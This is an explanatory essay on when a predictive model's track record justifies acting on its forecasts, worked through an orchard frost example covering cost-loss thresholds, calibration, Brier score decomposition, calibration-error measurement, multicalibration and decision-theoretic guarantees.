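# When a Good Forecasting Record Justifies Relying on a Model

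## What it means to rely on a predictive model

On spring nights a fruit grower has to decide whether to heat the orchard. A hard frost kills blossom and young fruit, but fuel costs money, and on most nights no frost comes. To decide, the grower consults a predictive model. This is a fixed procedure that turns information about a case, here the evening's weather readings, into a forecast, which is a probability for an outcome not yet known. Road crews use such models to decide when to grit, and doctors use them to screen for rare diseases. Suppose frost has followed about one in ten of the model's forecasts of 0.1, about half of its forecasts of 0.5, and so on. When does that record give the grower good reason to act on tonight's forecast? Statistics, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief) each provide part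 of the answer.

### When heating pays

Say that heating for a night costs 1,000, that a frost on an unheated night costs 5,000, and that heating prevents all the damage.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not heat | 5,000 | 0 |

Heating costs 1,000 whatever the weather. Leaving the heaters off costs 5,000 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average of 5,000*p*. So heating is cheaper when 5,000*p* is more than 1,000, or when *p* is above 0.2. In general, if protection costs *C* and an unprotected event costs *L*, one should act when *p* is above the action threshold, *C*/*L*.

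Meteorologists have known the rule for a century. Liljas and Murphy (1994), in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, found the ratio of protection cost to value at risk in two long-forgotten papers that Ångström published in 1919 and 1922. The ratio is still in daily use. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, scores the model's forecasts for users with many different cost-loss ratios. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to deciding whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, review is worthwhile when its cost is a fifth of the loss it would prevent, but not when its cost is two fifths.

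The derivation assumes that *p* is the real probability of frost, but the grower has only the model's estimate. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson proves the rule for "reliable" forecasts, meaning calibrated ones. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in a share *p* of the cases to which it gives probability *p*. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) likewise states the threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast.

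The value of such a model is the money it saves the grower. Suppose frost comes on one night in ten. Without a forecast, the grower can heat every night for 1,000 a night or never heat and lose an average of 500 a night to frost, so never heating is better. With perfect foresight, the grower would heat only on frosty nights and spend an average of 100 a night, so no forecast can save more than 400 a night on average. Now suppose a calibrated model gives a 0.4 probability of frost on a fifth of the nights and 0.025 on the rest. Heating only on the 0.4 nights costs an average of 200 a night over the season, and occasional frost on the other nights adds 100. The total is 300 a night, which is 200 less than never heating, or half of the possible saving.

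Studies of real orchards give similar results. *Frost forecasting and monitoring*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports a study by Katz, Murphy and Winkler of the Yakima Valley in Washington State. They estimated that, compared with using climate records alone, the frost forecasts of the 1970s added 34 percent of the total value of apple production, and that perfect forecasts would have added 52 percent. *The Value of Frost Forecasting* (Baquet, Halter and Conklin, 1976) used a different method and found that the official forecasts provided a similar proportion of the value of perfect ones, $5.39 per acre per day compared with $8.57.

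But a threshold of 0.2 is too high for a typical orchard. Richardson cites ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for winter road-gritting. A grower with a ratio of 0.03 should heat on many nights when frost is very unlikely. Most of those nights will pass without frost, but the wasted fuel doesn't mean that the model or the decision was bad.

Heaters also don't save all the fruit. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold in that case as *C*/(*L* + *C* − *M*), where *M* is the total cost of a frost to someone who did act, including protection. If heating saved only half the fruit, *M* would be 3,500 and the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If heating prevented all the damage, *M* would equal *C* and the formula would reduce to *C*/*L*. The loss also varies because, according to the FAO chapter, a crop's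 sensitivity to cold changes between bud break, bloom and small fruit. The orchard example uses the simple costs from here on, but a real grower's threshold would change through the spring even if the model stayed the same.

### Forecasts, records and the nights they come from

A predictive model can be very simple. One that the FAO offers to growers predicts the night's minimum temperature by multiplying the air temperature two hours after sunset by a fitted number and adding another. In the FAO's worked example, an evening reading of 9.0 °C gives a predicted minimum of −1.4 °C. To turn that into a probability of frost damage, the grower needs to know how large the errors in such predictions tend to be. Ångström already used a Gaussian model, or bell curve, to describe the accuracy of minimum-temperature forecasts. If the errors follow that curve with a typical size of 0.65 °C, as in one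 set of the FAO's sample data, and the crop is damaged below −2.0 °C, the probability of a damaging frost is a little under 0.2. That narrowly favours leaving the heaters off, though half a degree of error in the prediction would reverse the decision.

The outcome is what then happens, either frost or no frost. A track record lists a model's past forecasts with their outcomes. It is the only answer to an old complaint, which Richardson repeats, that probability forecasts are never wrong. If a model forecasts a 0.2 chance of frost on each of two hundred nights and frost occurs on ninety of them, the record can show that the forecasts were mistaken, though no single night could.

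Using the record as a guide to tonight requires an assumption about how past nights relate to tonight. The usual assumption is that all cases come independently from one probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possibility, with the probabilities adding up to one. For the orchard, each possibility is a combination of evening readings and morning outcome, such as clear and calm at 9 °C followed by frost, or cloudy at 9 °C followed by none. It is as if, every night, somebody drew a slip from an urn in which each slip lists one such combination, noted it, put it back and shook the urn. "One distribution" means that the urn's contents never change, and "independently" means that last night's slip doesn't affect tonight's. The probability of a whole sequence of nights is then the product of the probabilities of the single nights, *P*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = *P*(*z*₁) × … × *P*(*z*ₙ),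 with the same *P* throughout.

Under this assumption, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a model's success rate on test cases is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases, provided that somebody fixed the model before looking at the test cases. With many test cases, a large difference between the two is unlikely.

Taken literally, the assumption that cases are independent and share a constant base rate (the overall share of cases in which the outcome occurs) is also false of frost, because cold spells last several nights and the chance of frost changes between March and May. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, makes both halves of the assumption for simplicity. He considers a constant base rate a fair approximation over a season or less, but finds independence questionable for hazards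 such as heat waves, in which one extreme day tends to follow another. The urn is therefore an idealisation, and a large part of the problem is working out how much of the grower's confidence is still justified without it.

### Relying, believing and trusting

When the forecast probability of frost is 0.3, the grower heats but surely doesn't believe that frost is coming, since the odds are better than two to one against it. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer made the same point with the example of a person who sensibly carries an umbrella while thinking rain only 0.4 likely. He was objecting to the view, held by Timothy Williamson among others, that in practical reasoning one should rely only on what one knows.

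In *Partial Reliance*, Schulz answers the objection by treating reliance as a matter of degree. Someone who relies fully on a claim ignores the possibility that it is false, like a person who throws away a lottery ticket on the assumption that it lost. Someone who relies on a claim partially gives it some weight in their reasoning and gives the rest to its negation. The grower relies only to degree 0.3 on the claim that frost will come, which is enough at these costs.

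The grower's reasoning also depends on the number 0.3 itself. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user who compares the forecast with the cost-loss ratio, without further information about the forecast's reliability, as taking it "at face value". In Schulz's vocabulary this looks like full reliance on a claim about a probability, because the user decides without considering that the real figure might be 0.1. (John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, whom Schulz discusses, similarly read the umbrella case as action on a known chance of rain.) So a grower who is suitably tentative about the frost can still trust the model without reservation. People who ask whether a good record justifies reliance are mostly asking about this trust in the model.

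Reliance also differs from belief in what counts as a reason for it. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that reliance consists in action and responds to practical reasons, such as whether relying is worth it. If the price of fuel doubled, the threshold would rise to 0.4, and the grower would leave the heaters off at a forecast of 0.3 while holding the same opinion about the frost. Choosing to leave them off because of the forecast also counts as relying on it.

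Relying on a model also differs from trusting its maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports a widely held view, which goes back to Annette Baier, that trust can be betrayed whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. A broken alarm clock, for example, does not betray the people who rely on it. If the firm behind the frost model also sells heating fuel, the grower may think its owners are crooks and still do well to act on the forecasts, provided that a neighbour with no stake in the business has kept the record. Conversely, if the maker is an honest friend but nobody has ever checked the model, the grower has very little reason to rely on it.

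In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith recast Aesop's fable as a cost-loss table, where *C* is the effort of running up the hill and *L* is the loss of the sheep. The boy's character matters only through its effect on the probability of a wolf. If his cries have been true one time in five, and losing the sheep would be ten times as bad as making the run, the villagers should go even if he is a liar. Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. The motives of a model's maker still matter, since a maker who can quietly alter the model, or choose which past forecasts to publish, can make the record worthless as evidence.

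### Good reasons and good outcomes

One evening the forecast probability of frost is 0.05. The model has a long record on similar nights, frost has followed about one in twenty of its 0.05 forecasts, and nothing about the evening is unusual. The grower leaves the heaters off because the expected loss of 250 is well below the cost of heating. Frost then destroys 5,000 worth of fruit. Relying on the model was warranted even though it failed this time. Over twenty such nights, the grower should expect about one such loss and would still come out 15,000 ahead of a neighbour who heated on all twenty.

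The neighbour has downloaded a frost app that nobody has tested and that produces its numbers at random. Tonight it gives a 0.6 probability of frost, so the neighbour turns on the heaters. Frost comes and the fruit survives. The neighbour's reliance on the app was successful but unwarranted. If the app had given 0.1, the neighbour would have left the heaters off and lost the crop.

Reliance on a forecast is warranted when the evidence a person has at the time gives them good reason to act on it, whether or not acting on it turns out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes justified trust, which rests for instance on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. It allows that a person can be justified in trusting someone who isn't trustworthy. A poor model can likewise have a lucky run, and a grower who has examined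 that run with care then has good evidence for the false conclusion that the model is reliable. So a good outcome, a good model and a good reason for using the model can each occur without the others. Philosophers disagree about how much warrant depends on a person's evidence and how much on the actual reliability of the process behind the forecast, but on either view, one saved crop doesn't show that the neighbour was right to use the app.

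### Four questions about tonight's forecast

Whether the grower has good reason to act on the model depends on the answers to four questions. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Do the stated probabilities match frequencies? If frost really follows three in ten of the forecasts of 0.1, a grower who takes them at face value saves 1,000 of fuel on each such night and loses 1,500 of fruit on average.

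2. How strong is the evidence that they do? Three frosts in thirty nights with a forecast of 0.1 is a perfect score. But if the real frequency on those nights were 0.2, three frosts or fewer would still turn up about 12 percent of the time, even with independent nights.

3. Will they go on doing so? The grower may plant a new block in a frost hollow, or the springs may change. Grote and colleagues point out that statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind guarantees about a model's future accuracy, offers none once the model meets cases from a different distribution.

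4. Does the forecast settle this decision? The rule *p* > *C*/*L* minimises average expense, and Richardson notes that it suits a user who cares about nothing else. A grower whom two bad nights would bankrupt cares about more than that. In Stephenson's example of a month of freezing-day warnings, the system with the lowest expected loss gives false alarms on 8 percent of the days without a freeze, and the one that best limits very large losses gives them on 23 percent. The grower may also know things that the model does not take in, such as the reading on a thermometer at the bottom of the slope.

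## What calibration says and what it leaves out

To define calibration exactly, let *X* be the evening's readings, let *Y* be 1 if frost follows and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*X*) be the forecast that the model computes from the readings. The model is calibrated if, for every value *v* that it issues,

E[*Y* | *p*(*X*) = *v*] = *v*.

The left-hand side is the average of *Y* over all nights with forecast *v*. Since *Y* is always 0 or 1, that average is the share of those nights that had frost.

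Calibration averages over all nights with the same forecast, even though their readings may have been very different. A stricter condition is that the forecast matches the frequency of frost for each combination of readings, E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] = *p*(*x*). *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that meets this condition "Bayes optimal". Every Bayes optimal model is calibrated, but many calibrated models are far from Bayes optimal. Most of what calibration leaves out comes from the difference between the two conditions.

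### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose the grower's record covers 100 nights.

| Forecast | Nights | Frosts | Share of nights with frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |

A real record this short would rarely match so neatly, even if the model were calibrated, so treat these shares as the long-run ones.

Suppose a forecaster never looks at the sky but knows that frost comes on 22 nights in 100, and forecasts 0.22 every evening. She is calibrated too, because frost follows 22 percent of her forecasts. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, anyone who always forecasts the base rate is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts don't help the grower choose which nights to heat. With an action threshold of 0.2, the grower would heat on all 100 nights using her forecasts, but on only 20 using the model's.

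She lacks resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with an image classifier that labels half of all images correctly. A second model estimates the probability that each label is right, and people check the images on which that probability is low. Suppose the second model is perfectly calibrated. If it gives 0.5 to every image, it is useless for choosing which images to check. If it gives 0.6 to half of the images and 0.4 to the rest, keeping only the first half raises accuracy to 60 percent. With 0.8 and 0.2, accuracy on the images kept is 80 percent.

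### Scoring both properties at once

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 0.7 chance of frost scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if frost comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes the chance of frost is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if she says 0.7, but 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 1.

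On the 80 nights with a forecast of 0.1, the model's squared errors add up to 8 × 0.81 + 72 × 0.01 = 7.2. On the other 20, they add up to 14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.2. The total is 11.4, so the Brier score is 0.114. The forecaster who always says 0.22 has a Brier score of (22 × 0.78² + 78 × 0.22²)/100 = 0.1716.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such a difference comes from. Group the nights by forecast. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of nights in group *i*, *p*ᵢ the forecast on those nights, *f*ᵢ the frequency of frost among them, and *b* the base rate. Then

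Brier score = Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² − Σ *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first term is miscalibration, which is zero when every forecast matches its frequency. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", even though a high value is bad. The second is resolution, which is large when the frequencies are far from the base rate. It has a minus sign because higher resolution improves the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often frost occurs.

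The model's miscalibration is 0. Its resolution is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.22)² + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.22)² = 0.0576, and uncertainty is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716. The table compares the model with the constant forecaster and with a third forecaster, who copies the model but adds 0.2 to every forecast, giving 0.3 on 80 nights and 0.9 on 20.

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
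| Model | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.1716 | 0.1140 |
| Always 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |
| Model plus 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0576 | 0.1716 | 0.1540 |

The copyist is badly calibrated but still beats the constant forecaster. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a forecast improves on the base rate when its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. A grower who has the copyist's record can also correct her forecasts by reading 0.3 as 0.1 and 0.9 as 0.7, which recovers the model's forecasts exactly. Nobody can do that for the constant forecaster, whose forecasts never contained that information. But the correction requires a record of outcomes, and a grower who took the copyist's forecasts at face value would heat every night.

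A good Brier score therefore does not prove that a model is calibrated, and a bad one may only mean that the weather is hard to predict. Scores from different places are not comparable either. In a valley where frost comes on one night in fifty, always forecasting a 0.02 chance of frost gets a score of 0.0196, far better than the 0.114 of a model that gives useful forecasts in the grower's orchard.

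### Measuring miscalibration

Forecasters check calibration by eye with a reliability diagram, which has the forecast along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The 100-night record gives two points, at forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7, and both are on the diagonal. The copyist's points lie 0.2 below the diagonal.

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between forecast and frequency:

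ECE = E[ |E[*Y* | *p*(*X*)] − *p*(*X*)| ].

It is 0 for the model and 0.2 for the copyist. It is easy to compute when there are only two forecast values. But most modern models produce forecasts such as 0.1037 and 0.0982, and hardly any value occurs twice. A frequency calculated from one night is always 0 or 1, so it isn't useful. People therefore sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of frost there.

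*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide errors. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.05 chance of frost on 40 nights and frost comes on 6 of them, then forecasts 0.15 on another 40 and frost comes on 2. Both forecasts are off by 0.1, and the model gives the higher chance to the nights when frost was less common. But if all 80 nights go in one bin from 0 to 0.2, the average forecast and the frequency of frost are both 0.1, so the measured error is zero.

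Small bins cause the opposite problem. If a bin holds five nights with a forecast of 0.1, the observed frequency can only be a multiple of 0.2, so the gap is at least 0.1 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. This is one reason why, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports, the same model's measured ECE falls as the number of cases rises.

How well calibrated a model looks can also depend on where the bins fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

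Even without binning, a tiny change in a model's forecasts can change its ECE a lot. Gopalan and Hu give an example, adapted here to the orchard. Half of the nights are cloudy and never bring frost, and half are clear and always do. A model that forecasts 0.5 every night is calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If its forecasts change to 0.499 on cloudy nights and 0.501 on clear ones, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because frost never follows the first forecast and always follows the second. No grower would notice the change, and the new forecasts are if anything slightly better. Binning makes this worse, because the measured error then also depends on the number of bins. With 10 bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the measured error is 0.499. With 11, both fall in the middle bin and it is zero.

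*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states that more data does not remove this difficulty for the squared version of ECE when a model's forecasts vary continuously. Suppose such a model's forecasts of frost are all close to 0.5. Frost might have a 50% chance at every forecast value, which would make the squared error about 0. Or it might be certain at some values and impossible at others scattered among them, which would make the squared error about 0.25. If no value ever recurs, the records look alike in both cases, so any estimation method must be wrong by about 0.125 in at least one of them, however many nights of data it uses.

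We can solve this problem by assuming that frequencies vary less erratically from one forecast value to the next. Chatterjee and Barber sort the nights by forecast, multiply each night's error (outcome minus forecast) by the next one's, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to zero. If its forecasts around 0.1 are all too low, neighbouring errors tend to be positive together and the average rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues assume instead that the frequency never falls as the forecast rises. They merge neighbouring forecasts wherever the data violate this assumption, so the data determine the bins. For the European Centre's system, one of the Niamey systems, their method assigned a rain probability of 0.125 to all forecasts between about 0.17 and 0.38.

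It is less clear how much any of this matters in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous, smoothed measure on image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that its ranking of calibration methods stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. But *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2, a language model, on a multiple-choice test differed by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidence was nearly always one of a few round numbers such as 95 or 100. A small difference in ECE between two models therefore probably deserves little weight. But if a model gives several hundred events a probability of 0.1 and 30 percent of them happen, it is poorly calibrated on any measure.

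A simpler remedy is for the grower to round every forecast to the nearest tenth and use only the rounded number, though this loses some resolution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that ECE is straightforward to work with when the forecasts take separate, fixed values.

### Groups hidden in the average

Go back to the 80 nights with a forecast of 0.1, and suppose that the air was dry on 20 of them.

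| Nights with a forecast of 0.1 | Nights | Frosts | Share of nights with frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Moist air | 60 | 2 | 0.03 |
| All | 80 | 8 | 0.10 |

The model is still calibrated. But on dry nights the chance of frost is three times the forecast and well above the threshold of 0.2, so a grower who relies on the forecast leaves the heaters off when heating would be worth the cost. The reliability diagram doesn't show this. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history. If there are few such patients, even a serious error about them barely affects the overall figure.

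Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It fixes a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires calibration inside each of them:

E[*Y* | *p*(*X*) = *v*, *X* in *G*] = *v* for every forecast *v* and every group *G* in the collection.

In practice, an algorithm finds the group with the largest gap between forecast and frequency, shifts that group's forecasts to close the gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. Here it would raise the forecast on the 20 dry nights from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower it on the 60 moist nights to about 0.03. This improves the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.103. All of the gain is in resolution, since overall miscalibration was already zero. The forecasts are now more informative, as well as better calibrated within each group.

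The obvious weakness is that somebody has to choose the groups. If the collection includes windy nights and nights after rain but not dry nights, the fault may well remain. Checking every possible group isn't practical. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that finding the worst group is itself a hard learning problem, so existing methods use a list fixed in advance. The published experiments for one leading method used at most three attributes (race or ethnicity, gender and type of insurance), which gave roughly 14 to 28 combinations.

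Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, attribute the slow uptake of multicalibration in industry partly to this need for hand-made lists. Their method, developed at Meta, needs only a list of features such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's own forecast to find regions where the forecast is off, corrects the forecasts, and repeats the process until results on held-back data stop improving. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, the corrected version significantly outperformed the existing one on 24. The existing versions already used Platt scaling, a standard correction that applies one curve to all forecasts. These are the company's own figures, and on a second platform calibration error rose by more than 7 percent for about a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed most of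 the failures to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data.

Calibration measured in small groups is also noisy. With enough groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance, and a grower who sorted 100 nights by cloud, wind and humidity would find one. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that measures that ignore this problem are mostly noise. After adjusting for it, the study still found more miscalibration within groups than the whole-population figure showed in most of its comparisons.

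### Two right answers for one night

If one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of frost tonight and another gives 30 percent, both can be calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu remark in a footnote. For example, Anna looks only at the clouds, and Ben looks only at the wind. Over 40 nights, frost came as follows:

| | Calm | Windy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Cloudy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
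| All | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 16 of 40 |

Anna gives a probability of 0.6 on clear nights and 0.2 on cloudy ones. Ben gives 0.5 on calm nights and 0.3 on windy ones. Both are perfectly calibrated. Tonight is clear and windy, so Anna says 0.6 and Ben says 0.3. They differ because Anna is averaging over clear nights and Ben is averaging over windy ones.

Frost came on half of the clear, windy nights, but neither Anna nor Ben forecast a 50% chance, and the grower couldn't have worked it out from their two forecasts. The same row and column totals would fit a record with frost on 2 of 10 clear, windy nights, 10 of 10 clear, calm nights, 4 of 10 cloudy, windy nights and none of 10 cloudy, calm nights. That weather would be odd, but Anna and Ben would make the same forecasts and be just as well calibrated, even though the frequency of frost on clear, windy nights like tonight would be 0.2, lower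 than either forecast. Averaging two calibrated forecasts therefore has no general justification.

The 0.5 is the frequency of frost on clear, windy nights, which may not be the real probability of frost tonight. Taking humidity or soil moisture into account would give a different figure. The problem of deciding which set of nights should count is called the reference class problem. If enough details are included, no past night matches tonight in every respect. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) observe in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that a model multicalibrated for every group, down to groups of one, would have to give the true probability of each case. But nobody could check that without seeing many repetitions of every possible case.

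Roth and colleagues go further and doubt that the data determine a probability for a single night at all. They compare a world where the chance of rain is 0.5 every day with one where God picked half of the days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and certain not to on the rest. Records of rain from the two worlds would look the same. A model can therefore be calibrated even if the true probability for every night is 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.6 is best read to mean that frost follows on 60 percent of the nights when this model gives 0.6. Applying that figure to tonight means treating tonight as an ordinary member of that group.

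Some forecasts are still better than others. Roth and colleagues prove that when two models disagree substantially on many cases, the data will show that at least one is wrong. In the cases where one model's forecast is well above the other's, the two models imply different averages. If there are many such cases, their actual frequency will differ clearly from at least one of those averages. Anna and Ben disagree about clear, windy nights, for which the recorded frequency is 0.5, so both should change their forecasts for those nights to 0.5. Each such correction lowers the squared error of the model it changes. Since that error can't fall below zero, the corrections soon end, and the two models then agree about nearly every case.

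Two reconciled models may agree before their predictions are accurate, and they can still disagree on a few cases. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people on whom the models still differ, who asks why he should be content with agreement about everyone else. They answer that cases like his are rare enough to deserve extra care, such as referral to a panel of experts. For the grower, that might mean walking down the slope with a thermometer on the one or two nights a season when two good models still disagree.

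## When a calibrated forecast can be acted on as if it were true

A grower who heats whenever the forecast is above 0.2 is treating the forecast as the real probability of frost. If a calibrated forecast is all the grower has to go on, no other way of using it does better, even though the forecast often isn't the real probability and two calibrated models can disagree about the same night.

Gopalan and Hu state this as a theorem about decisions in general. A decision is a set of actions with a payoff for each combination of action and outcome, and a rule assigns an action to every forecast value. The best-response rule chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. The theorem is that, when the model is calibrated, this rule has the highest expected payoff of all rules that use only the forecast. This holds for every such decision, so a grower and a road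 crew with very different costs can both act on the same forecasts.

### Why the best response wins

In the grower's record, the model gave a 0.1 chance of frost on 80 nights, and frost occurred on 8 of them. It gave a 0.7 chance on 20 nights, and frost occurred on 14 of them. With two forecast values and two actions, there are only four possible rules for choosing an action based on the forecast.

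| Nights on which the grower heats | Fuel | Fruit lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.7 only | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Every night | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| No night | 0 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Forecast of 0.1 only | 80,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 |

The best response with a threshold of 0.2 is the first rule, which is also the cheapest.

To prove the theorem, group the nights by forecast. A rule that uses only the forecast has to take the same action on every night in a group, because it has no way to tell those nights apart. Now take the group with forecast *v*. Since the model is calibrated, frost comes on a share *v* of its nights. If *u*(*a*, 1) is the payoff of action *a* with frost and *u*(*a*, 0) the payoff without, the average payoff of *a* in the group is

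*v* × *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *v*) × *u*(*a*, 0).

The grower maximises this same quantity by treating *v* as the true probability, so the best response is the best single action for each group. Because the average over all nights is a weighted average of the group averages, a rule that is best in every group is best overall.

The proof uses only the average chance of frost across all nights with the same forecast, not the true probability on each night, and calibration guarantees that this average matches the forecast. Some of the nights with a forecast of 0.1 may have had a real chance of 0.3 and others almost none.

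Conversely, if the best response is the best rule for every possible decision, the model must be calibrated. If the event follows a forecast more or less often than the forecast states, some decision threshold lies between the forecast and the actual frequency, and a user with that threshold does worse by taking the forecast at face value. This happens to the grower if frost follows 30 percent of the forecasts of 0.1.

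### What the orchard forecasts are worth

With perfect foresight, the grower would heat only on the 22 frosty nights and spend 22,000. With no forecast, the cheapest policy is to heat every night, which costs 100,000. Following the model costs 60,000, so the forecasts are worth 40,000 per 100 nights, about half the 78,000 that perfect forecasts would be worth.

That value depends as much on the grower as on the model. A grower whose threshold is below 0.1 would heat after either forecast, so the model never changes the decision and is worth nothing to them. Richardson cites cost-loss ratios in that range, from 0.02 to 0.05, for real orchardists. They would need a model that can identify nights when the chance of frost is 1 or 2 percent.

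Calibration also lets the grower budget. Suppose that next spring the model gives 0.1 on 60 nights and 0.7 on 40. The grower will heat on the 40 nights, at a cost of 40,000, and, if the model is still calibrated, should expect six frosts on the other 60, at a cost of 30,000. The grower can work out the expected total of 70,000 from the forecasts, before seeing any outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues call this guarantee "no surprises" and the theorem's guarantee "no regrets". The ICLR Blogposts article gives the example of a bank that refuses loans when the predicted probability of default is above a cut-off. With a calibrated model, the bank can estimate its profit at each possible cut-off without waiting to see who defaults. The bank lends too little if the model overstates the risk of default, and too much if the model understates it.

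### A useless forecast and an unlucky night

The theorem compares ways of using one forecast, so it doesn't imply that the forecast is any good. It also applies to the forecaster who always gives 0.22, although no way of using her forecasts beats heating every night.

The theorem also guarantees only that acting on a calibrated model's forecasts is optimal on average over the model's inputs. It is generally not optimal for each input, as Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, which gives a short version of the same proof. Jessica Hullman (2024) observes, in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that doctors and their employers may have to show that a particular decision wasn't negligent. A model's calibration is weak evidence of that, since another calibrated model might have given the same patient a quite different probability.

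A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. As Gopalan and Hu recount, Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can bring her calibration error towards zero over many days by picking forecasts partly at random, guided by her past errors. This works even if an opponent who knows her method and past forecasts chooses the outcomes. Hullman distinguishes such "clever posthoc error accounting" from making good individual decisions.

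### What miscalibration costs

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the grower needs to know how much a given amount of miscalibration can cost. The copyist from the last section forecasts 0.3 and 0.9 where the model forecasts 0.1 and 0.7. A grower who takes the copyist's forecasts at face value spends 100,000 instead of 60,000, so the miscalibration costs 400 a night. It costs a neighbour whose threshold is 0.5 nothing, because he heats only on the nights with a forecast of 0.9, as he would if he knew the frequencies.

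Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, measures the worst case over all users. For a single decision, the loss is the expected payoff of the best rule that uses the forecast, minus the expected payoff of the best response:

loss = max over rules *r* of E[*u*(*r*(*p*), *Y*)] − E[*u*(best response to *p*, *Y*)].

Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest value this can take for any decision whose payoffs all lie between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a calibrated model. Gopalan and Hu give its relation to expected calibration error (ECE):

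ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The copyist has an ECE of 0.2, so her CDL is between 0.04 and 0.4. The grower's payoffs span 5,000, from no cost to a lost crop. A user with stakes of that size can therefore lose at most 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000 a night by taking her forecasts at face value. The grower actually loses 400.

The lower bound comes from an artificial decision in which the user names a number *a* and receives 1 − (*a* − *Y*)². If the user treats the forecast as true, the best response is to repeat it, but the best rule is to name the actual frequency. The difference in expected payoff is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is the miscalibration term of the Brier score and equals 0.04 for the copyist.

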